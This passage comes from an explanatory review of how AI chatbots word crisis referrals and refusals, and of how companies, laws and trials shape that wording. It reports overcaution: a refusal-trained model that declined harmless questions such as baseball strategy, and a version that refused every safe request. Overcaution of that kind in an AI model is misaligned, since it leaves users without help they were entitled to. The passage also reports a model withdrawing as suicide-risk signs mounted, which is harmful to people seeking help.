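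A chatbot can also respond badly by withdrawing from the conversation. In Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 clinicians and trainees played clients who revealed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model, and rated 829 of its replies. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to say more. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did offer to keep talking, so the problem may be limited to this one older model. Judd and colleagues argue that a person could take this withdrawal as dismissal and stop looking for help. They also cite research showing that asking about suicide in a clinic doesn't put the idea into people's heads, which removes one reason for a chatbot to back away.

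Neither study involved anyone in distress. A real person might explain or soften a refusal, but the simulated user in the 2026 study never did. The researchers also accessed the chatbots directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may add safeguards. We therefore know how chatbots respond when someone declines a referral, but not which response makes the person more likely to get help.

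### Outdated and foreign numbers

A chatbot that writes all its own responses can give the wrong crisis-line number, even if it avoids the stock phrases some people dislike. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. When ChatGPT avoided a direct answer and suggested a hotline, it consistently gave an old number instead of 988.

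The harm in this case was probably small, because the American lifeline kept its old ten-digit number working when it introduced 988 in 2022. But a three-digit number is much easier to remember and dial in a crisis, and other helplines may not keep their old numbers. The study dates from late 2024, and ChatGPT's replies have changed since.

A model can give an outdated crisis-line number because much of the text it learned from was written before the number changed. A script can also go out of date, but one edit corrects it for everyone.

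ChatGPT also often declined to answer directly when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, a question clinicians had rated as low-risk. A scripted referral would have been more helpful, because it contains the information the person had asked for.

Chatbots may also give a crisis number for the wrong country. Someone in Manchester who dials 988, for example, won't reach the American lifeline. There seems to be no published count of how often chatbots make this mistake, and the high referral rates in recent tests don't rule it out. Nepal and colleagues found that 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource, but a reply could meet that standard with a number that was out of date or useless where the person lived.

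A chatbot often can't tell where someone is. In the example from Claude Opus 5, the model gave numbers for both the United States and the United Kingdom, and a website for finding help elsewhere. Koko chose services from a list according to the user's country. A chatbot could also take the number from a list that someone keeps up to date, and write only the sentences around it. None of the users quoted by Tang and colleagues complained that a helpline's number was the same every time.

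## How AI companies and lawmakers set the wording

Somebody is responsible for a helpline number taken from a list and can correct it, but nobody has that role for most of a chatbot's stock phrases, because the language model picks them up in training. The company scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that scored well. If a short apology like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from OpenAI's chatbot reliably scores well, the model will keep using it.

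Companies also write some fixed text themselves and display it beside the model's replies. New York and California now require certain notices as well.

### Scoring a reply with yes-or-no statements

The scores usually come from a reward model, which the company trains to predict how people would rank possible replies. The chatbot can therefore pick up the rankers' mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how people ranking replies about self-harm at OpenAI favoured those with an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped anyone abroad. Fixing a mistake like this often means collecting new rankings, which is slow and expensive.

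Their alternative uses a checklist for part of the job. A second language model, called the grader, reads each reply and estimates how likely it is that each of 21 simple statements about it is true, for example that the reply contains a short apology, criticises the user's values, or encourages the user to get professional help. Rules then sort replies into five classes based on these estimates: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed material. The rules depend on the request. A question about making a bomb calls for a "hard refusal", a question about suicide methods calls for a more sympathetic "soft refusal", and a harmless question calls for an answer.

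The training then uses this score:

Total reward = default reward + (w₁ × φ₁) + (w₂ × φ₂) + … + (wₙ × φₙ)

The default reward comes from a reward model trained only on how helpful replies are. Each φ is a number describing the reply, such as the probability that it is judgmental, and each w is that number's weight.

In the example below, someone asks how to build a bomb. It uses the simplest weights that Mu and colleagues tried, which apply only to the five classes: 1 for ideal, ⅓ for acceptable, −⅓ for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The probabilities and default rewards are invented.

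| Reply | Grader's estimate | Default reward | Reward from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 85% ideal, 15% acceptable | 0.20 | 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 | 1.10 |
| "I can't help with that. Your request is reprehensible." | 5% acceptable, 95% unacceptable | 0.50 | (0.05 − 0.95) ÷ 3 = −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Working instructions | 15% unacceptable, 85% disallowed | 0.80 | −0.05 − 0.85 = −0.90 | −0.10 |

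The default reward alone would have put the instructions first and the polite refusal last. Adding the rules reverses the order.

In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues had a computer find the weights. They generated replies whose correct order they already knew. If a better reply's total didn't exceed a worse one's by at least 1 point, they penalised the weights by the shortfall. In the example, the polite refusal scores 0.90 higher than the lecture, so the penalty is 0.10. The lecture scores only 0.30 higher than the instructions, so the penalty is 0.70, and the computer would keep adjusting the weights to widen that gap.

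The method worked well by OpenAI's standards. When members of the research team judged the replies, the model trained with the checklist avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of the safe requests. A model trained on human safety rankings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85% of the safe requests. For example, it apologised and refused when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

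An earlier version of that second model had refused every safe request in the test. The researchers traced the problem to the human rankings, where only a third of the safe requests came with an example of a bad refusal. This gave the model too few examples of refusals that were wrong. The safety rankings made up about 1% of the reward model's data, so a small, unintended gap in training data can give a chatbot a very noticeable habit.

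### What the checklist rewarded

The published rules for a hard refusal describe a stock phrase almost exactly. An ideal reply contained only a short apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't comply. Mentioning company policy or suggesting professional help counted against a reply, and a refusal that offered a safer alternative would also have fallen short of ideal. In the sample replies, the trained model answered requests for malware and bomb instructions with the same sentence, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

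Participants in the refusal experiments by Wester and Zheng and their colleagues liked this kind of reply least. Mu and colleagues tested whether replies followed the policy rather than whether people liked them, so their good results don't contradict those experiments. OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. That may help explain why the closely related GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals when Li and colleagues tested it. But the published checklist was a simplified example, and OpenAI may have used different rules in its products.

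Under the rules for soft refusals, an ideal reply to someone asking about suicide methods had to acknowledge their feelings and encourage them to seek professional help, preferably without listing resources. The researchers marked down one sample reply because it gave the American lifeline's number. The reply they labelled ideal recommended mental health professionals and named no helpline. Leaving out helplines prevents a chatbot from giving someone a foreign number, but it also omits what many organisations would consider required content.

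OpenAI has since found a better solution. A sample reply it published in October 2025 suggests texting 988 "if you're in the U.S." The company also seems to have changed its mind about disclaimers in these conversations. The 2024 checklist favoured reminding users that the chatbot isn't a trained professional, but the 2025 Model Spec marks a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" as a violation. So a stock phrase may reflect what a company thought was good a year or two earlier, and it may have started as a reasonable attempt to fix another problem.

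### From judging requests to judging answers

Another weakness of training a model to either answer or refuse is that its choice can depend on how the user phrases the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about igniting firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused in one sentence when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

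Yuan and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 differently. They taught it to choose among three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

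The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*):

Reward = *h* × *s*

The reward is a reply's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A perfectly safe one-line refusal might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward would be 0.1. An equally safe refusal that gives a reason and suggests something useful might earn 0.6. Full instructions for something dangerous might be as helpful as possible, but their safety score is 0, so their reward is also 0. The earlier method added the scores, so a very helpful reply could in principle make up for breaking a rule. Multiplying them makes that impossible for a serious violation.

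The newer method counts "indirect" help as helpful, such as a safer alternative or a clear and well-reasoned refusal. The extra content that the 2024 checklist discouraged after a hard refusal can therefore raise the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the *reply* would make harm materially easier. For example, ChatGPT may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a working procedure. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, ChatGPT should politely refuse to give even harmless general information.

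To test the change, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 point and a reply with some safety education 2 points.

The comparison by outside reviewers is more convincing. Three to five people judged each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the newer version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the newer version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. But like the raters in the counterspeech studies, these reviewers read replies to somebody else's request, so they had no reason to feel accused or let down. They also weren't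 asked about trust.

The middle option, the safe completion, looks a lot like the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. Both give general information and leave out what the user could act on. The important difference is whether the model discloses the omission. GPT-5 does so in its sample reply about fireworks, first saying which details it won't give and then directing the reader to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. But the definition of a safe completion doesn't require this disclosure, and the experiments didn't measure whether users could tell that something was missing.

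*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own approach works on the explanation and alternatives but keeps the refusal explicit, so the omission isn't hidden from the user.

### ChatGPT and the phrases that assumed distress

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations several times in late 2025. In September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would pass such conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users who didn't ask might have noticed the tone change mid-conversation without knowing why.

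In October, OpenAI updated the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that replies that fell short of its own guidelines became 65 to 80% less common. The table gives the results on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies meeting the guidelines in automated tests, previous GPT-5 | Same tests, updated GPT-5 |
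|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% | 97% |

For psychosis and emotional reliance, the automated tests showed much larger improvements than the clinicians found, though the tests used a different comparison model and different conversations. Both evaluations measured whether ChatGPT wrote what OpenAI and its advisers wanted, not whether a person in distress believed the reply or did what it suggested.

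One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a frightened person who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It says firmly that this can't happen, suggests ways to calm down, and adds, "You're not in trouble. You're not being judged." Somebody that scared may well need to hear this, but ChatGPT also began to offer similar comfort to people asking everyday questions, who don't need it. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". The training for crises may have affected ordinary conversations too, but this is a guess, and OpenAI hasn't said what caused the change.

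Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that Reddit users complained of feeling "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees used the same word about an unnecessary referral. Some users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. Hall writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

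All of this is good evidence that people were annoyed, but not that they stopped trusting ChatGPT. A person can make fun of "take a breath" and still believe the chatbot's answer about mixing two medicines. Even the cancelled subscriptions are ambiguous, since people also stop paying for things that merely irritate them. The complaints do suggest that trust could suffer when a chatbot wrongly treats a user as upset, because the user may wonder what else it misreads. A survey could have measured how common this reaction was, but a Reddit thread can't.

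OpenAI responded in March with *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which promises fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer moralising introductions, and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one of its paired examples, a user asks for help with calculations for a very long archery shot. The older model opens with a paragraph about what it can't do, then offers some general physics. The newer one agrees to help and asks for the arrow's weight and the distance.

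These two replies differ in much more than their openings, because the newer model offers help with real archery, which the older one tried to avoid. If users preferred the newer reply, they may have been responding to that help. The two dating replies are closer to a pure change of wording, and the change is smaller than it first seems, because GPT-5.3 Instant mostly moved the reassurance to later in the reply. It dropped "you're not broken" from the start, but further down it told the user "You might not be the problem" and that the explanation was "Not a personal failure".

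The newer model also did slightly worse on some safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the proportion of replies containing nothing disallowed fell from 92.3% to 89.5% in difficult self-harm conversations, and from 92.0% to 91.1% in simulated long conversations. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. On a set of health questions, the model had become better at expressing uncertainty where there was real doubt, but it scored about 10 points lower on handling possible emergencies and 5.5 points lower where the right advice depended on local health services that the user hadn't specified.

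GPT-5.3 Instant was a new model whose scores could have changed for many reasons, so the results don't prove that removing disclaimers made ChatGPT less safe. It also improved on other measures, including emotional reliance. The results are still a reason for a company to retest the content of its safety advice whenever it changes the tone. A friendlier tone doesn't make up for being worse at recognising emergencies, and user ratings probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

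OpenAI has kept revising ChatGPT's manner since then. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), released in May, promised a more natural tone and better use of what the user had already shared. That month the company also described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. Versions of GPT-5.6 replaced that model in August (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* lists a more consistent tone among its aims. The company's list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, includes an update to GPT-6 Luna from late October. Researchers studying how people react to ChatGPT's phrasing therefore have to record which model they tested and when.

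### Anthropic's objection to a fixed rule

OpenAI's published checklist required that a soft refusal encourage the user to seek professional help. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives an argument against rules like this one. If a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in the unusual cases where that doesn't serve the person, the model might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It might then act that way in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

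This argument is about how a script affects its sender. Earlier sections considered whether readers might see a stock disclaimer as self-protective. Anthropic worries that using one could lead the model to classify itself as self-protective, and that the model might then become so.

This is a hypothesis, and no published study seems to have tested this particular rule. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, adding a referral to every emotional conversation for one copy and only to those where it would help for the other. They could then compare the copies on unrelated tasks in which self-protection and helpfulness conflict, such as admitting to a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. Mu and colleagues used four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check that their checklist left the model's general abilities largely intact, but those tests wouldn't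 detect a change in character.

Even if Anthropic is right, its argument applies to unnecessary referrals, not to all fixed content. Under the company's constitution, Claude should still always point people to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Following this rule nearly always serves the person, so Claude has little reason to think it is doing so to protect itself.

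### Crisis banners

A company can display the most important information separately instead of relying on the model to provide it. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier to trigger a helpline banner beside Claude's reply, so the helpline numbers don't depend on what the model learned in training.

The banner also lets a company keep the required content fixed while varying the model's replies as much as it likes. If the number is already on the screen, the model doesn't have to repeat it after every message and could instead ask what is stopping the person from calling. The replies still have to be consistent with the banner, since one telling someone the model is all the support they need would undermine it.

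The main weakness is the classifier. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that even an accurate detector produces many false positives when looking for something so rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags one in 100 others. Out of 100,000 messages, 50 would contain real signs. The classifier would show the banner for about 48 of them, but also for about 1,000 messages from people who weren't suicidal, so only about one banner in 22 would be relevant. If it wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, about one banner in three would be relevant.

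An unnecessary banner does far less harm than a missing one, so a company should accept many false alarms. But people who often see an irrelevant banner may get used to it, or feel misjudged by the app, as users of GPT-5.2 Instant did.

It isn't clear how many people call because of a banner. The Koko trial is the closest evidence, because its list of services was also fixed, checked and matched to the user's country. But everyone in the trial saw the list, so the trial can't show how many would have found help without it.

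### What New York and California require

Two American states now require some scripted safety messages by law. Both laws cover companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, it requires companies to have a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and to notify users that the companion isn't human at the beginning of an interaction and every three hours after that.

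California's governor approved the state's law in October 2025. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), treats adults and children differently. The table compares the two laws as first enacted.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | All users, at the start | Users whom the chatbot might otherwise mislead, and all known minors |
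| Repeated reminder | All users, every three hours | Known minors, at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts | A published protocol, including a referral to a crisis line or text service |

California's rule depends on whether "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required reminders for every user, at the start and every three hours, much as New York does.

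Companies must also tell Californians that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. People harmed when a company breaks the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In the law's text, July 1, 2027 applies only to a new duty to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, though Epstein Becker Green gives it as the date the law takes effect.

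California's law requires a "clear and conspicuous" notification but leaves the wording to the company, which could use one fixed sentence, rotate several, or fit the message to the conversation. A banner with a helpline seems to meet the requirement for a crisis referral, whatever the model writes beside it. The threat of a lawsuit probably still encourages companies to use fixed text, since they can easily prove that they displayed a standard notice.

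The annual reports will include how many crisis referrals each company issued. These counts will be useful because almost nothing is publicly known about how often companion apps make referrals, but they won't show whether anyone called. The law also doesn't cover what a chatbot should do after a user declines a referral, which is where Nepal and colleagues found the largest differences between chatbots.

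### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, think the reminders could do harm. Michigan State University (2026) describes their commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The researchers cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they already know their companion isn't human. A reminder therefore gives these people no new information.

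In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo explains that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. Reminding users that no human is listening could therefore encourage them to reveal more, which would strengthen the attachment the reminder was supposed to weaken.

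The researchers also worry that someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may be distressed to be told, in the middle of a painful conversation, that their companion isn't a person. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and who wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows how serious such an attachment can become, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death. The researchers expect less risk in less emotional conversations.

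The case for reminders is stronger for some users. Children may not understand what a chatbot is as well as adults do, and a chatbot that speaks convincingly and has a human name can deceive an adult. Telling people at the start that they are talking to a machine also avoids suspicion. Patients distrusted the screening assistant Asa when it invited them to chat as if it were a real person, and a plain disclosure might have worked better. None of the objections from Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is a strong argument against telling people once.

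The researchers are more persuasive about repetition. A person who has known for months that their companion is a machine gains nothing from reading it again, and will probably stop noticing a message that never changes. The three-hour reminder also reaches only unusually heavy users, such as people who talk to a companion all evening. Someone who chats for half an hour a day never sees it. Heavy users may most need an interruption, but if the researchers are right, they may also be the people the message is most likely to hurt.

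The studies cited in the commentary show that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human. Knowing this could still weaken attachment a little, or a reminder might help when a user has forgotten it. The commentary calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Until a study randomly assigns users to different reminders, both the benefit and the harm remain plausible guesses.

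Such an experiment should test the reminder's two possible messages separately. Most users already know the fact in "You're talking to an AI", but they may not have noticed the one in "You've been here for three hours, so take a break", which also suggests what to do about it. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, though no law required it to. California's notice for minors has to include both messages, so if teenagers there start logging off sooner, it will be unclear which message persuaded them.

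## How to test varied wording without losing reliable content

An organisation that wants to replace a script needs to know whether the new wording is still correct and whether people respond to it better. It can check correctness by examining the messages, without involving anyone in distress. It needs a trial to find out how people respond, usually with many people and many wordings.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* ends with a typical script: "If you or someone you know needs support now, call or text 988". The notice also offers a web chat and a Spanish version. Suppose an American company's chatbot shows this notice whenever a user mentions suicide. Regular users have stopped reading it, so the company wants to vary the wording.

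### Separating the required content

The company should start by writing down what every version has to convey:

- the service, which is the 988 lifeline for users in the United States;
- how to reach it, by calling or texting 988 or using the web chat, in English or Spanish;
- when to act, which is now, if the reader or someone they know needs support.

The greeting, the acknowledgement of what the user wrote, the order of the sentences and the length can all vary.

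Paraphrasing is most likely to distort the instruction about when to seek help. "If things become unbearable, text 988" gives the right number but tells people to wait until they feel worse. "Text 988 if nothing else works" presents the lifeline as a last resort. A program that only searched for the digits would approve both messages. The company needs to write each requirement as a statement that a reviewer can mark true or false, such as "The message invites the reader to contact 988 now, without waiting for things to get worse."

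Some clinicians would want this notice to include more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH, a scoring guide for chatbots talking to people at risk of suicide. Under the guide, a chatbot should name a specific crisis service that is open around the clock and encourage the person to contact both a professional and someone they trust. If the danger is immediate, it should also urge the person to stay with someone and keep away from anything they could use to hurt themselves. A company that adopts these requirements should add them to its old script too. Otherwise its trial would compare two different sets of advice, and nobody could tell whether the wording made any difference.

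### Three ways to vary the wording

The company could ask clinicians to approve 20 complete messages and have software pick one each time. It could use a template, in which a language model writes a sentence or two of framing and the software adds an approved sentence with the number. Or it could let the model write everything.

Suppose a user writes that since their father's funeral they go to bed hoping not to wake up. With a template, the model might write, "Losing your dad and then facing every night like that sounds very lonely," before the approved sentence about 988. A prewritten message from the bank could acknowledge distress only in general terms.

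| | Bank of approved messages | Template with free framing | Fully generated message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the number | People, once | People, once | The model, every time |
| Fit to what the user wrote | Loose | Close | Closest |
| Likeliest failure | Reviewers miss a flaw, or the number goes out of date | The framing undercuts the number ("You probably don't need this, but...") | Any of these, or a wrong or missing number |
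| What to check | Each message, before launch | The whole message, every time | The whole message and the number, every time |

Telling a model to put safety first isn't enough to ensure safe replies. In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady they were. In some versions, they added a policy for adapting the reply that ranked safety and correctness above everything else. Six of 72 cases with this policy failed a minimum safety standard, compared with one of 72 in the comparison condition. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 15.7 more. The researchers work for Area2, the company that developed the description of users' states, and they don't claim that the policy made replies safer.

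*PresenceBench* also includes a useful control for testing tailored messages, in which some replies were based on a description of a different state from the one the user was supposed to be in. If people like those replies as much as the tailored ones, the benefit may come from the extra instructions rather than the tailoring. The study was too small to determine whether this was true of its own replies.

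### Checking messages and checking the grader

Because generated replies vary, the company should test a sample in advance and also check each message before the user sees it. Ordinary software can compare the service and the number with a current list for the user's country. An AI grader can then judge the statements about meaning. This should be a different grader from any used to train the model, because the model may have learned to satisfy that one. If a draft fails either check, the user should get the old fixed notice, which is less varied but has the right number.

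Bentley and colleagues compared AI graders with human experts. They had language models play users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and four language models rated the same conversations with the same guide. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. Agreement between the main AI grader, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81.

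On that evidence, an AI grader agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but a company should care most about the dangers the grader misses. Most of the clinicians chose the worst rating, "high potential for harm", in 106 cases. The AI graders caught between 82 and 90 of these, depending on the model, so they missed roughly one in five. Running the same grader again wouldn't help much, because each model mostly repeated its own ratings.

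The clinicians weren't a perfect standard either. When two of them disagreed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. The AI grader also seemed to match them less well when simulated users disclosed little, so a company should include vague messages when it validates its own grader. The researchers and clinicians all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, and no one outside it has repeated the validation yet.

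VERA-MH covers whole conversations, so these figures don't measure how well a grader would spot a flawed crisis notice. The company can test this by planting errors. Clinicians could take 300 correct messages and change a digit in some, delay the advice in others, and add a discouraging opening to the rest, then mix them with several hundred untouched messages. The share of planted errors that the grader catches is its sensitivity. The share of correct messages that it rejects shows how often users would get the old notice unnecessarily.

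### What a clean test proves

If the company generates 3,000 messages and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple way to estimate how high such a rate could be, often called the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, as long as *n* is above 30. For 3,000 messages, the limit is about 0.1%.

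The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean result became implausible. If the checks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

An upper limit isn't an estimate of the error rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 runs of a model typically turn up no failures, so researchers can't tell whether a change to the model made failures rarer. Kaur (2026) gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely as it would be if the model failed half as often, so such a run barely helps us tell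 which rate is right.

A company can easily overstate its clean result in three ways:

- The checks may not be independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs sometimes aren't. Suppose the 3,000 messages came from 30 test conversations, with 100 messages each. With a correlation of only 0.05 between messages from the same conversation, they would be worth 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 500 independent checks. The limit would then be 0.6%.
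- The grader may miss errors. If it catches 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.
- The test cases may be easier than real ones. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice, tested six chatbots in role plays that clinicians had designed. Axios reports that the chatbots handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but struggled with subtler signs. A clean run on explicit statements puts no limit on failures with hints.

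If the company finds an error and edits its instructions to the model, it should also repeat the test with new cases. The edited instructions may do well on the old cases only because someone wrote them with those cases in mind.

Even a true limit of 0.1% may be too high. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If one in 1,000 of them got a wrong number, that would be 1,200 people a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks with no errors. Having software insert the number takes far less work, which is the best argument for using a template instead of fully generated text. Clinicians and graders can then concentrate on the framing.

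### Why one wording per condition proves little

Once its messages are correct, the company might randomly assign 10,000 people to see either the old notice or a new, warmer one, and ask how likely they would be to contact the lifeline. If the new notice scores higher, the company has good evidence that it does better than the old one, but very little evidence that warm notices in general do better than formal ones, because a single well-chosen phrase might explain the result.

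The psychologist Herbert Clark made this criticism of language experiments in 1973, and Jackson and Jacobs extended it to research on messages in 1983. According to Brashers and Jackson (1999), in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*, Jackson and Jacobs asked researchers to include several messages in each condition and to treat the differences between them as random variation. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, set out a way to analyse such experiments and showed how badly results can mislead when researchers ignore this variation. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* says that most researchers would hesitate to compare five people with five other people, yet many do the equivalent with the materials they show.

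Studies of crisis messages have the same problem. *Don't dumb it down*, a study of jargon in messages about COVID-19 and other subjects, lists its reliance on one set of messages as a limitation. For example, news coverage may have made the COVID-19 jargon more familiar than the jargon about flooding. Researchers can use several messages in one study, or run many single-message studies and pool them later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares the two strategies and favours the first as more dependable and efficient.

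The effect of a given wording choice varies a lot between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical average effect was a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of effects expected in a new study included effects in the opposite direction. Telling people "but you are free" to refuse, a standard remedy for reactance, did better than most, with an average correlation of 0.175, but its expected range still extended just below zero.

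Suppose that wordings of the crisis notice differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where people's responses have a standard deviation of 1. The average of *k* wordings then has a variance of 0.3² ÷ *k*. Comparing two conditions doubles this variance, so the choice of wordings alone adds a standard error of:

0.3 × √(2 ÷ *k*)

This standard error is 0.42 with one wording per condition and 0.09 with twenty. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. An advantage of 0.16, like that of tailored over generic health advice, would therefore be almost impossible to detect with one wording and still hard to detect with twenty. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 55 wordings per condition, even with unlimited participants. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit in psychology experiments generally.

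The 0.3 figure is an assumption. The effects in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review typically varied between studies by about that much, but those studies covered different subjects and audiences, so paraphrases of one short notice may well differ less. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the added standard error would be 0.14 with one wording and 0.03 with twenty.

The company didn't draw its wordings at random from all possible ones, but *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that it doesn't have to, as long as it could have chosen others. How the company plans to use the result matters more. Wolsiefer explains that an analysis which ignores differences between materials applies to new people only if they see exactly the same materials. That is fine if the company will only ever use its bank of 20 messages, but not if it uses generated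 text, because future users will see wordings that nobody tested.

### Separating variation from good writing

A bank of 20 new messages could work better than an old script because people see something different each time, or just because the new messages are better written. To separate these explanations, researchers can use the same 20 wordings in both groups. Each person in the fixed group would see one randomly chosen wording every time, while each person in the varied group would see a different one each time. Both groups would then get equally good writing on average, so most of the differences between wordings would cancel out.

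A mixed model can analyse the results:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ

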